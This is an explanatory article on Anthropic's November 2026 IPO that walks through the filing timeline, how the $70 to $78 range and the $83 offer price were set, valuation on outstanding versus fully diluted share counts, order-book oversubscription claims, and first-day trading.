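# Anthropic's November 2026 IPO: the offer price, the enlarged share sale and the first day of trading

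## What Anthropic sold, and how an IPO gets its price

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude artificial-intelligence (AI) models, first sold shares to the general public in November 2026. Such a sale, followed by trading on a stock exchange, is called an initial public offering (IPO), and Anthropic's was the largest on record. The company had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. On 18 November, Anthropic (2026) announced that it was selling 980 million shares at $83 each. Trading began on the Nasdaq exchange the next day. The first trade was at $111.50, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and the shares closed at $97.17.

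Seven co-founders started Anthropic in 2021 as an AI developer with a stated focus on safety. It wanted money from public investors mainly to pay for computing power. It already had $131 billion in cash in October, but had committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A week later, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) put those commitments at $895.4 billion, nearly seven times the cash, and reported that the latest quarter's revenue of $17.0 billion fell slightly short of operating costs.

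The public bought Class A common stock, which carries one vote per share but gives little control. A single Class F share, held by a company of the seven co-founders, has 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters, and a trust whose trustees have no financial stake elects a majority of the board. Anthropic also has Class N shares, held mostly by strategic business partners, which have the same economic rights as Class A but generally no vote. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought about 313 million Class N shares in a private sale alongside the IPO, also at $83, as Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November. Those shares are not part of the 980 million.

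### From the filing to the first trade

An American company that wants to sell shares to the public must first register them on Form S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. Most of the registration statement is the prospectus, which describes the company's business, accounts and risks, and the terms of the sale. Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft on 1 June, which did not commit it to a sale. Anthropic (2026) wrote at the time that the draft gave it "the option to go public" after the SEC's review, if market conditions allowed. The SEC reviews the company's disclosures but does not judge whether the shares are a good buy, and the prospectus carries a notice of this on its cover.

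Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October. The price and number of shares were blank on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Both were still blank a week later in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which included the third-quarter results.

The company and its underwriters, the banks that run the sale, fill in the blanks. Underwriters market the shares, collect orders, buy the shares from the company and resell them to investors. They pay the company a little less per share than investors pay them, and this discount is their fee.

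A provisional price range of $70 to $78 came out on 10 November, giving investors something to react to before the banks took orders. Anthropic opened its roadshow, a round of presentations in which a company's managers make their case to possible buyers, the same day (Anthropic, 2026). Part of the roadshow was public. Anthropic posted an eleven-part video on its IPO website, with segments on its products, its approach to computing power and its financial model.

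Interested investors tell the underwriting banks how many shares they want and at what price, and the banks record these orders in the order book. The orders are not yet binding, because US law forbids a company to accept offers until its registration statement takes effect. A fund can therefore ask for more shares than it wants, or withdraw on the last afternoon, without penalty. In this case, investors ordered about six times as many shares as were on offer, a ratio known as the oversubscription.

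The SEC declared the registration statement effective on 18 November, and the company and its lead banks could then set the offer price, the single price that every investor in the IPO pays. They may set it outside the range and may also sell more shares than the preliminary prospectus provided for, which bankers call upsizing. Anthropic did both. The underwriters then decide the allocations, or how many shares each investor receives. When investors order several times as many shares as are available, most get far fewer than they asked for and some get none.

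Trading normally starts the next day, some time after the rest of the market opens at 9:30 a.m. Nasdaq first runs an opening auction, which it calls the "IPO cross", to gather buy and sell orders for a time and then match them at one price. It matched the orders for Anthropic's stock at 11:50 a.m.

The underwriters paid for the shares and took delivery on 20 November, a day after public trading began. The timing works because trades on American exchanges settle one business day after they are made. Bankers call the exchange of money for shares the closing of the offering, which is unrelated to the closing price.

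Two other contract terms affect how many shares investors can trade. An over-allotment option gives the underwriters 30 days to buy up to 15% more shares from the company at the offer price, less their discount. For Anthropic, this meant up to 147 million more shares. A lock-up limits the number by barring existing holders from selling for a set time after the IPO. The shares that holders are free to sell on the market are called the free float, which is usually a small part of a newly listed company.

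### The offer price, the opening price and the closing price

News reports tend to run these prices together, but different people paid them, and to different sellers.

Only investors who received an allocation could buy shares at the offer price of $83. Most had applied through one of the banks or through a brokerage with a share of the deal. Anthropic and the co-founders who sold alongside it received the money from this sale, minus the underwriters' discount.

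The auction on 19 November set the opening price of $111.50. Anyone with a brokerage account could put in an order, including everyone who had asked for shares at $83 and not received them. The sellers were investors who had just been allocated shares and insiders whom the lock-up allowed to sell. Anthropic received nothing from these trades. A week before the auction, Barrett and Hanford-Ostmann (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO* that financial experts advised small investors to look beyond the hype and understand the risks before buying on the first day.

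The closing price of $97.17 was the price at the end of the regular session. It was open to the same public as the opening price, and it matters mostly as a yardstick. The first-day return, the figure by which people usually judge an IPO, is the percentage change from the offer price to the first close:

(97.17 − 83) ÷ 83 = 17.1%

Hardly anyone who bought on the exchange earned that 17.1%. An investor who was allocated 100 shares paid $8,300 for them, and they were worth $9,717 at the close. Someone who bought 100 shares in the opening auction paid $11,150 and was down $1,433, or about 13%, by the close.

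Money left on the table estimates how much more the sellers could have raised. It is the first-day closing price minus the offer price, multiplied by the number of shares sold. This assumes that the sellers could have sold every share at the closing price, which is a large assumption for a sale this big.

The value of the whole company at any of these prices depends on how its shares are counted. A fully diluted valuation includes both existing shares and those the company owes through options, stock awards and other commitments. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, valued the company at around $1.1 trillion with the shares at about $85. Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) gives about $1.5 trillion for a few days later, even though the shares were cheaper by then. The lower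 figure most likely leaves out shares that the higher one includes.

### Sellers, banks and buyers

Anthropic created 956,351,354 new shares for the offering and received the money from their sale. Existing shareholders, whom the prospectus calls "selling stockholders", sold the other 23,648,646 shares, about 2.4% of the total.

These were the seven co-founders: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and chair of the board; and Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Each sold 3,378,378 shares, according to Novaknown's account of the final prospectus. At $74, the midpoint of the price range, those shares were worth almost exactly $250 million, so the founders presumably settled on a sum and worked back to a share count. At $83, the shares brought each of them about $280 million. Each founder kept 237 million to 241 million shares,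 according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley led a group of 22 underwriting banks. In most IPOs the lead banks keep the order book, advise the company on the price and have the main say over allocations. The company is their client and generally wants a high price, but the funds buying the shares are also regular clients and want a low one. Much of the argument over whether IPO prices are too low starts from this conflict.

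The large investors in an IPO are institutions such as mutual funds, pension funds and hedge funds. Their orders are big enough to move the price, and the banks talk to many of them directly during the roadshow. Small investors, called retail investors, are individuals who apply through a brokerage app or website, and they usually get a small portion of the shares. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail*, relayed a Bloomberg report on 28 October that the company might set aside as much as a fifth of the shares for individuals. Novaknown describes the eventual reservation, also up to 20%, as about double the usual share. The 20% was a maximum, so individuals could receive less.

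A few buyers fit neither group. Chris Liddell, an Anthropic director, bought 60,240 shares at the offer price, for a total of almost exactly $5 million.

Nasdaq lists the shares under the symbol ANT and runs the market in them. It has no role in setting the offer price, which the company and the underwriters choose privately. The next day, buyers and sellers at large publicly set a price for the stock for the first time, in the exchange's auction.

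### Timeline

The process took a little under six months, most of it out of public view. The first trade came 24 days after the public filing.

| Date (2026) | Event | Price and number of shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Anthropic submits a confidential draft registration statement to the SEC | Not yet set |
| 26 October | Anthropic files its Form S-1 publicly | Blank |
| 2 November | Amendment No. 1 adds third-quarter results | Blank |
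| 10 November | Amendment No. 2 adds the price range; the roadshow starts | $70 to $78; 825 million |
| 17 November | Amendment No. 3 | $70 to $78; 825 million |
| 18 November | The SEC declares the registration effective; Anthropic and the underwriters price the IPO | $83; 980 million |
| 19 November | Trading starts on Nasdaq | First trade $111.50; close $97.17 |
| 20 November | The offering closes, with the over-allotment option used in full | $83; 1,127 million |

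Anthropic (2026) confirmed on 26 October that it had not yet decided the price range or the number of shares, so both were set in the two weeks before the roadshow. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), from the day before pricing, still lists 825 million shares at $70 to $78 on its cover. The only sign in the official documents that day that the terms might change was the standard warning that the information was "not complete and may be changed". The next day, the price was $5 above the top of the range and the sale was 155 million shares larger.

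## How the $70 to $78 range was set

Anthropic and its lead banks had to publish a price range before taking any orders. Sellers in that position estimate a price from what investors paid in the last private funding round, the prices of similar listed companies, and what large investors have told them in early meetings. Then they adjust for how the market is doing that week. By custom they also aim somewhat low, because cutting the price during the roadshow signals trouble, while raising it signals strong demand.

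Banks do not publish their calculations. Much of the evidence they had is public, though, and it pointed to very different prices.

### The price in the May funding round

Anthropic last raised private money in late May 2026, less than six months before the range was set. It took in $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money, which put it ahead of its rival OpenAI for the first time (Fortune, 2026). The May price served as a rough floor because those investors had bought shares they could not easily sell and would expect the public to pay more.

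Forge Global, a marketplace for shares in private companies, lists that price as $589.01 a share. This was before Anthropic split its stock ten for one on 17 September, as the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (2026) reported on the day of the public filing. Each Class A or Class N share became ten, each worth a tenth as much. The May investors therefore paid the equivalent of $58.90 per post-split share, and comparing the unadjusted $589.01 with $83 would wrongly show a fall of 86%.

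The range was 19% to 32% above that, and the offer price of $83 was 41% above it.

### Two ways to count the shares

Total valuations are harder to compare because Anthropic has two very different share counts. *Anthropic IPO* (Bercea, 2026) takes both from the final prospectus. About 13.22 billion shares would be outstanding after the IPO and the private sale to the seven technology companies. The fully diluted count, which adds shares the company owes to employees and others, was about 18.14 billion.

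Multiplying each count by each price gives the following values for the company:

| Price per share | Where it comes from | 13.22 billion shares outstanding | 18.14 billion shares, fully diluted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70.00 | Bottom of the range | $0.93 trillion | $1.27 trillion |
| $78.00 | Top of the range | $1.03 trillion | $1.41 trillion |
| $83.00 | Offer price | $1.10 trillion | $1.51 trillion |
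| $97.17 | First day's close | $1.28 trillion | $1.76 trillion |
| $111.50 | First trade | $1.47 trillion | $2.02 trillion |

The two counts differ by 4.92 billion shares. At $83 those shares are worth about $408 billion, and at $111.50 about $549 billion.

This is why news reports on 10 November gave such different valuations for the same price range. *Anthropic targets valuation around $1T in blockbuster AI IPO, below initial expectation* (Sorace, 2026) and The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) both gave a figure of up to $1.02 trillion. ABC News' *Anthropic seeks $70 to $78 a share in new IPO filing* (2026) gave about $1.3 trillion. *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* (Nolan, 2026) stated that its figure was fully diluted.

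All of these figures are consistent with the share counts. The count in the final prospectus includes a sale of 980 million shares, 155 million more than Anthropic was planning on 10 November. Without the extra stock, about 13.07 billion shares would have been outstanding, worth $1.02 trillion at $78 each. ABC's figure fits the middle of the range on the fully diluted count. The investor and blogger Parekh (2026) pointed out at the time, in *AI: Anthropic Puts a Price on Its IPO*, that the $1 trillion and $1.4 trillion headlines could both be right. The difference between outstanding and fully diluted shares also accounts for the $1.1 trillion and $1.5 trillion that Quiroz-Gutierrez and Novaknown gave after trading began.

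At $83 a share, a May investor had a paper gain of 41% on that round's price of $58.90. The May valuation of $965 billion must have included options and other promised stock, because dividing it by $58.90 gives about 16.4 billion shares, more than were outstanding even after the IPO. It should therefore be compared with the fully diluted value of $1.51 trillion. The $1.10 trillion value counts only outstanding shares, so it shows a rise of just 14%. The fully diluted value rose 56%, but that overstates any investor's gain because part of the increase is new stock. Anthropic created about 1.42 billion shares in the IPO and the private sale alone, including the 147 million that the underwriters took up under their option.

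The fully diluted figure is also flawed, because it makes the company look somewhat more valuable than it is. It multiplies the share count by the share price without accounting for the money employees must pay to turn their options into shares. It also counts stock that employees have yet to earn as if they already had it.

### Revenue and the operating loss

Anthropic had no long record of profits, so investors valued it mainly on its current and forecast revenue. Wang (2026), in *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast*, reported for Reuters in August that Wall Street was looking further ahead than usual. The company was projecting revenue of roughly $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028. The $2 trillion valuation being discussed that month was about ten times that forecast, while the top of the eventual price range valued the company at about seven times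 the forecast.

The first amendment to the prospectus, on 2 November, added third-quarter results. Revenue was about $17.0 billion, roughly twelve times what it had been a year earlier. Quarterly growth slowed sharply, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, according to *Anthropic's lower-than-expected IPO valuation might not top SpaceX* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic also had an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. Operating results exclude financing costs and changes in the value of financial instruments.

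The amendment of 10 November, which contained the price range, also reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached about $81 billion at the end of October, up from roughly $71 billion a month earlier. Annualized revenue, or the "run rate", is what a company would take in over a year if it kept earning at its latest pace. It is an unaudited indicator, and for a company growing this fast it is well above reported sales. Four quarters of revenue at the third quarter's level would total only $68 billion.

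In late October, Mowshowitz called the third quarter's growth disappointing. He attributed it partly to Anthropic's models having temporarily weakened relative to its rivals', and guessed that growth would pick up again in the fourth quarter. The October figure fits that guess, but one month is weak evidence.

Dividing the valuation by annualized revenue gives a multiple that investors can compare across dates:

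- In May, when the run rate had just passed $47 billion, the private investors paid about 20 times revenue.
- In August, Parekh put a $2 trillion IPO at roughly 30 times a run rate of $65 billion. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO: investors expect $2 trillion in October*, made it 43 times, because he used the $47 billion that Anthropic had last disclosed.
- On 10 November, the range came to about 16 to 17 times the new figure of $81 billion.

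So at $70 to $78 a share, public investors would pay more per share than the May investors had, but less for each dollar of revenue. The concession was sizable, since the May multiple applied to October's revenue would have valued the company at about $1.66 trillion, or some $92 a share. However, fast-growing companies' multiples usually fall as growth slows, and the company's growth had just slowed.

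Comparisons with other companies were less helpful. Oreskovic (2026) observed in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* that Anthropic was the first company to go public whose whole business is building the most advanced AI models. Google and Meta also build such models, but they earn their money from search and social media, and SpaceX, which owns an AI developer, also launches rockets. The closest match, OpenAI, had no public share price. Before the prospectus came out, the data firm PitchBook's *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) scored Anthropic 8.2 out of 10 for business quality and OpenAI 4.8, but three of the five parts of Anthropic's score depended on information that the company had not yet disclosed.

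### Why the net loss was so much larger

Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Operating losses were about $1.3 billion, and nearly all of the rest came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments.

A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a company borrows $100 through a note that converts into ten shares, at a time when its shares are worth $10. If the shares rise to $30, the lender can exchange the note for shares worth $300. A company that carries the note at its current value must then raise the debt in its accounts from $100 to $300 and report the $200 difference as a loss, even though it has paid out no money. If the company does well and its shares rise further, the reported loss grows.

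Anthropic had raised money through notes like these and through SAFEs (simple agreements for future equity), under which an investor pays now for shares that the company will issue later. It also had derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share price. As the value of Anthropic's stock soared, the amount it owed on paper soared too. Bercea attributes most of the net losses of $42 billion for 2025 and $81 billion for the first half of 2026 to these revaluations. Mowshowitz attributed the first-half loss to the rise in the stock, and noted that the company's cash flow over those six months was positive, at $3.9 billion.

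The revaluations do reflect a cost to other shareholders, who own a smaller part of the company once the notes become stock. But a full share count already includes those new shares, so an investor who uses one to value Anthropic and then also marks it down for the net loss counts the same cost twice.

### From $2 trillion to $1.4 trillion

The $2 trillion valuation that people came to expect over the summer was never Anthropic's own figure. Dina, relaying the *Financial Times*, reported in August that six of the company's backers expected it. They already owned the stock and stood to gain from a high valuation. Later that month, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that the chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, had been briefing investors and had avoided discussing valuation. Companies may sound out large investors this way before filing publicly, which lets them hear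 investors' estimates before giving their own.

In September, private trading in claims on Anthropic's shares implied a value above $2 trillion, more than double the May figure (Kitson, 2026, *Anthropic’s value for IPO reaches around $2tn due to the AI boom*). These prices deserve little weight because such markets are small and the people most eager to own the stock set the price. Anthropic also warned investors to assume that public offers of its shares before the IPO were invalid.

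When the prospectus came out in late October, Reuters was reporting a possible valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion and a sale of $100 billion or more (Mawson, 2026, *Anthropic’s $2tn IPO bet divides analysts*). According to *Anthropic IPO Valuation Talks Drop to $1.3 Trillion* (2026), which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting, the valuation under discussion fell from $2 trillion in early October to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after Anthropic briefed investors on its financial performance. By 6 November, prospective investors were discussing $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion.

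The second step followed a crash in technology stocks. On Thursday 5 November, the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, fell 6.4% and lost roughly $2.3 trillion, its largest one-day loss in dollar terms. Democrats had made large gains in the midterm elections that week, and investors feared stricter regulation of AI and more obstacles to building data centers. The following Monday, Nvidia's shares fell more than 4% after its board opened an investigation into reports that Chinese intelligence had targeted its chief executive. Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI developers use, and it was about to invest in Anthropic alongside the IPO.

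By Bloomberg's chronology, the bigger drop came before the sell-off, when investors saw how the business was doing, although most press accounts blamed the sell-off. Aman Verjee of Practical Venture Capital told Forlini that enormous spending on computing and slower third-quarter growth had made buyers hesitate, and that the market's fall had dampened enthusiasm further.

Some large investors wanted a much lower price. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic may need to cut IPO ambitions as investors balk* (2026) cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the sell-off had spooked key buyers and that Anthropic might have to accept less than its $1.5 trillion target. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's $1.5 Trillion IPO Faces Investor Pushback Amid AI Stock Selloff* (2026) relayed that some prospective backers favored about $1 trillion and others suggested a smaller or later sale.

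Whether that was a harsh demand depends on the share count. On the fully diluted count, $1 trillion meant about $55 a share, less than investors had paid in May. On the shares outstanding, it meant about $76, within the range Anthropic published a few days later. The reports do not specify which count the investors meant. If they meant the fully diluted count, as private investors usually do, Anthropic rejected their demand.

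EconoTimes' *Anthropic Sets Preliminary $70-to-$78 IPO Range, Targets $1.02 Trillion Valuation* (2026) described the terms as below the $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion valuation that Bloomberg had reported. That probably compares an undiluted figure with diluted ones. On a fully diluted basis, the price range implied a valuation of $1.26 trillion to $1.41 trillion, which starts within the range Bloomberg reported and ends above it.

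### The terms that went out by mistake

Late on Monday 9 November, banks received a copy of Anthropic's filing that showed about 867 million shares at $70 to $80, for a sale of up to $69.3 billion. Within hours, the company told them that the pricing details were inaccurate and that it would update the filing, according to Parekh's summary of a Reuters report. Anthropic did not explain what was wrong. The version it filed on Tuesday had 825 million shares at $70 to $78, for a sale of up to $64.4 billion.

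Parekh passes on a Wall Street theory that the first set of terms looked likely to break the record for money raised, which SpaceX had set in June with a $75 billion sale. With a 15% over-allotment option, the withdrawn terms could have raised almost $80 billion, above that record, and the filed terms $74 billion, just below it. But SpaceX raised $86.2 billion including its option, so neither version would have beaten it on equal terms. A late change of mind about the price or a clerical error would explain the episode just as well. The bottom of the range stayed at $70 in both versions.

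### What investors and critics made of the range

On the day the range came out, several investors told Forlini that Anthropic had aimed low on purpose. Lior Prosor of the venture-capital firm Deep33 called the pricing "smart" because it offered nervous investors a chance of a gain while still raising the money Anthropic needed for computing. Darian Shirazi of Gradient, another venture firm, thought the company wanted good press. In Shirazi's view, an IPO whose shares fall after pricing usually brings months of bad coverage, and a lower starting price helps to avoid that. Verjee, too, thought the lower valuation left plenty of room for the shares to rise.

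These were outsiders inferring a motive. Their explanation is plausible and matches the custom of starting low, but a company would also have published the same range if its banks had told it that buyers would pay no more that week. The sell-off makes the second explanation hard to dismiss.

Others thought that any price near this level was far too high. *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’* (Dina, 2026) reported in October that the research firm New Constructs had given the deal that label and estimated that Anthropic might be worth $144 billion. The firm calculated that, to justify a $2 trillion valuation, Anthropic would need profits twice as large as Nvidia's by 2035. *Unprecedented Test Of Investor Gullibility* (Tiarsmith, 2026) presented the same critique as a percentage, saying the stock could be overvalued by as much as 93%, since $144 billion is about 93% less than $2 trillion.

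The cut in expectations did little to weaken that objection. The $144 billion estimate works out to about $8 a share on the fully diluted count, almost 90% below even the $70 low end of the range. Such an estimate depends almost entirely on how long growth lasts, and Mawson found in October that analysts were divided on that point. Those in favor cited growth, demand and falling costs, while those against warned that buyers could overpay. On the day the range was set, The Straits Times described similar worries about heavy spending, debt, regulation and whether AI companies could turn growth into profit.

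## The orders for the shares, and who received them

The banks began collecting orders on 10 November, the day Anthropic published its price range of $70 to $78, and stopped a week later. By then investors had asked for nearly $500 billion of stock. The IPO came to only $81.3 billion even after Anthropic enlarged it, so the banks had to refuse most of what investors had ordered.

### The roadshow

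Anthropic's roadshow included public events as well as private meetings with large funds and the video on its website. One event, planned for 13 November, was a live-streamed appearance by Dario Amodei with Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources* (2026), described these events as a way to bolster demand.

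Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO orders near 7 times supply, beating SpaceX’s pace*, reported that investors questioned Anthropic's lead over its rivals, its revenue forecasts and its bill for computing power. According to the amended prospectus of 10 November, between 5% and 7% of revenue in the first nine months of the year came from customers whom Anthropic later found to have broken its usage policy or commercial terms (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is reportedly oversubscribed as founders sell $1.75bn*). The company had tightened enforcement in August and September and expected this to slow growth. Investors still ordered far more shares than were on offer.

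### Orders with and without a price limit

An investor can order shares in an IPO at whatever price the company and its banks choose, or set a maximum price. Some investors submit a schedule that asks for more shares at lower prices.

Suppose an order book contains three orders: 10 million shares at any price, 6 million at up to $80, and 4 million at up to $75. Demand is then 20 million shares at $75, 16 million at $78 and 10 million at $83. Adding up the orders without regard to their price limits gives 20 million shares, which is twice the demand at $83. An order for a fixed dollar amount also buys fewer shares as the price rises. For example, $100 million buys about 1.28 million shares at $78 and about 1.20 million at $83.

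The lead banks can see this breakdown but do not disclose it, and the press usually reports only the totals, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the nearly $500 billion in orders had a price limit below $83.

As the book fills, the banks give investors guidance on roughly where the price is heading, which pushes those with low limits to raise them or drop out. The first hint came on 10 November, the first day of the roadshow, when the *Financial Times* reported that bankers were preparing to raise the valuation to $1.5 trillion or more, or about $83 a share on the fully diluted share count. The report already suggested the eventual price, though "or more" left room for a higher one.

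On the morning of Tuesday 17 November, the last day for orders, Anthropic was formally guiding investors to the top of the range or above, and the book was due to close at 4 p.m. New York time, according to a Bloomberg report that 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO Draws $10 Billion-Plus Orders, Pricing at Top of Range* (2026) relayed from a social media post. That left investors with a limit of $78 or less a few hours to reconsider.

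### How the reported demand grew

People who knew the state of the order book spoke anonymously to reporters throughout the week. Their figures agreed well with one another, although some of these people may have had an interest in making the deal look popular.

Reuters reported that orders had reached about twice the shares on offer by the end of the first day. On 11 November, Bloomberg put them at several times the offer and attributed the demand to very large, anchor-sized orders. By 12 November, both Bloomberg and Reuters were reporting orders of about six times the offer. Bloomberg raised its figure to nearly seven times on Sunday 15 November. *Anthropic IPO orders hit nearly 7 times shares on offer* (Pereira, 2026) was among the reports that repeated this figure the next day.

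On 17 November, Bloomberg reported that the book contained several orders of $10 billion or more each. The following afternoon, a few hours before pricing, total orders were reported at nearly $500 billion, with about $400 billion from institutions and close to $100 billion from individuals. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders*, pointed out that people were still comparing this total with the original 825 million shares.

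The multiples shrink once the divisor is the 980 million shares that Anthropic in fact sold:

| Date of report | Reported demand | Shares ordered | Value at $83 | Multiple of 825 million | Multiple of 980 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 November (end of day) | About twice the offer | 1.65 billion | $137 billion | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 12 November | About six times | 4.95 billion | $411 billion | 6.0 | 5.1 |
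| 15 November | Nearly seven times | 5.78 billion | $479 billion | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| 18 November | Nearly $500 billion | 6.02 billion | $500 billion | 7.3 | 6.1 |

The table rounds "nearly seven" up to seven and "nearly $500 billion" up to $500 billion, so its last two rows are slightly too high. Both rows may describe the same orders, because seven times the original offer of 825 million shares is worth $479 billion at $83 a share, which a reporter could fairly call nearly $500 billion. If the $500 billion total was instead calculated at $78 a share, it represents 6.4 billion shares, or 7.8 times the original offer, which would mean that orders kept growing after the weekend.

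"Seven times" and "six times" can both be correct for the same order book, because the first compares the orders with the planned sale and the second with the enlarged one.

Orders for ten times the shares on offer would be hard to reconcile with these numbers. At $83 a share, they would have been worth $685 billion based on the original 825 million shares, or $813 billion based on 980 million. Orders of $500 billion would be ten times the offer only if the offer were $50 billion of stock, or about 600 million shares. Somebody might get that figure by counting just the shares left for new investors after existing backers had taken theirs, but the resulting multiple would not be comparable with the others.

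### Kedrosky's objection

On the day of pricing, the investor and writer Paul Kedrosky (2026) dismissed all such multiples as an "underwriter-manufactured marketing statistic" in *Anthropic and the IPO Oversubscription Myth*. In his account, the banks choose the size of the offering, help set the price, solicit the orders, decide who gets shares and then leak the result. An IPO goes ahead only if orders exceed the shares on offer, so the public hears only about oversubscribed ones.

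Kedrosky also argues that the orders themselves are inflated. Funds expect to receive only a fraction of what they ask for, and their orders are not binding, so they ask for more than they want. Kedrosky once bid for all of Facebook's IPO. Kedrosky calls the resulting ratio "almost meaningless" as a measure of real demand.

A little arithmetic shows how far this could go. If every fund wants $100 million of stock and expects to receive a sixth of its order, every fund orders $600 million. In general:

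reported oversubscription = real demand ÷ expected fill rate

Real demand here is a multiple of the shares on offer, and the fill rate is the fraction of an order that the investor expects to receive. If investors expected to receive a sixth of what they ordered, orders for six times the shares on offer would mean they wanted exactly as many shares as were for sale. If they expected a third, they would have wanted twice as many.

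Reports of high demand can also increase orders. By 12 November bankers were warning some investors that they would receive fewer shares than they expected, and the press was reporting a multiple of six. A fund that read this and still wanted the same number of shares had good reason to order more. Some of the rise in the multiple from two to seven may have come from funds responding to reports of the rise.

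Kedrosky also argues that heavy oversubscription is a bad sign for people who buy once trading starts. When Unitree, a Chinese robotics company, went public in August 2026, retail investors ordered 5,526 times the shares available to them. The shares opened at several times the offer price, then fell 46% from their early high within a week. They were still worth nearly four times the offer price, so only people who had bought on the market lost money.

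The broader evidence is a 2008 study of 256 Hong Kong IPOs from 1993 to 1997, which Kedrosky summarizes. The researchers grouped the IPOs by how heavily investors had subscribed:

| Demand | Average first-day return | Next six months | Next twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | −20.3% | −11.3% |
| Medium | 14.9% | not given | not given |
| Low | −6.7% | 0.9% | 24.8% |

This supports the warning about buying later, but it counts against the claim that the ratio is almost meaningless. In Hong Kong, the ratio separated IPOs that jumped on the first day from IPOs that fell. One reason it worked so well is that applicants there had to pay in advance for all the shares they requested at the time. American funds pay nothing in advance, so their orders should be less reliable, and both parts of the Hong Kong result are weaker evidence about Anthropic's IPO.

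### What the price and the first day's trading add

Some of the demand was certainly real, because investors could still withdraw without penalty when the price was set at $83, above the range, and enough of them stayed to buy all 980 million shares. Ehsan considered the higher price and larger sale a stronger signal than the $500 billion in orders, because banks usually raise both only if they expect demand to last beyond the first trade. That is a fair argument, but it establishes only that about one-sixth of the orders by value held at $83.

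The first day's trading indicates that investors wanted more stock than they received. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares opened 34% above the offer price and closed 17% above it, on a day when American stock indexes hit seven-month lows. If investors had received all the stock they wanted, there would probably have been few buyers at $111.50.

But the unmet demand cannot have been nearly as large as the unfilled orders. Individuals had asked for close to $100 billion of shares and could receive at most about $16 billion, which left more than $80 billion unfilled. Vanda Research, which tracks trading by non-professionals, projected that their purchases and sales of Anthropic's stock would total $700 million to $800 million the next day, the first day of trading, and that they would end it as net buyers of $50 million to $60 million. CFi.CN's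 *Anthropic “Super IPO”* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting, relays both figures. Together, the figures imply purchases of roughly $400 million, about half a percent of the unfilled orders.

That comparison is a little unfair, because someone who wants shares at $83 may not want them at $111.50, and Vanda's figures probably miss some buyers, especially abroad. Even so, the gap is very large and is the best evidence for Kedrosky's view that people asked for far more shares than they wanted. No similar figure exists for the funds that missed out.

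Kedrosky also noted that American web searches for "Anthropic IPO" were about a third of those for "SpaceX IPO" at the same stage. The trading data again lend some support, since individuals' net purchases of Anthropic shares were about half the $118 million that Vanda recorded on SpaceX's first day. Their total trading was the highest for any IPO in Vanda's records, which go back to 2012, but many of them were selling.

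The ratio is more useful for comparing one deal with another, because funds inflate their orders in every popular IPO and the banks have seen the same clients do it many times. A person familiar with Anthropic's book told Bloomberg that demand was much stronger than SpaceX's had been at the same stage, and that the only comparable deal was the 2020 IPO of Snowflake, a data-storage company whose shares rose 112% on their first day. Anthropic's shares did gain more than SpaceX's, which had opened at $150 after being sold at $135, a rise of 11% compared with Anthropic's 34%. But Anthropic's gain was far smaller than Snowflake's, perhaps because Snowflake raised only $3.9 billion, and a shortage of shares in a small sale can push the price up much further.

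Anthropic's first-day return looks like that of a medium-demand IPO in the Hong Kong study. Prices set by traders who were risking money were a better guide to the first day's result than the order book. On 17 November, traders on the platform Liquid valued the company at $1.7 trillion, or about $94 a share on the fully diluted count, which was $3 below the first day's close.

The warning to later buyers came true almost at once. On 20 November the shares fell another 8.5%. Singh (2026) calculated in *Anthropic's $83 IPO* that investors who had paid $83 were then up about 7%, while those who had bought at the opening were down about a fifth. But two days of trading are a weak test of a claim about six and twelve months, and technology stocks were falling generally, with Nvidia down about 14% that Friday.

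### How the banks divided the shares

On average, investors received about 16% of the shares they ordered, or 980 million of roughly 6 billion. If the banks also allocated the 147 million shares covered by their over-allotment option, as underwriters normally do at the outset, the average was closer to 19%.

Few investors received the average fraction of their order. American banks do not have to fill the same fraction of every order, and they rarely do. Regulators forbid certain favors, such as steering shares to the executives of a company whose business the bank hopes to win. Otherwise the lead banks decide, together with the company going public. They tend to prefer funds that they expect to hold the stock for years, that took part seriously in the roadshow and that give the bank regular business. They also have a reason to leave some investors out altogether, since a large fund that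 receives too few shares to matter to it often sells them right away.

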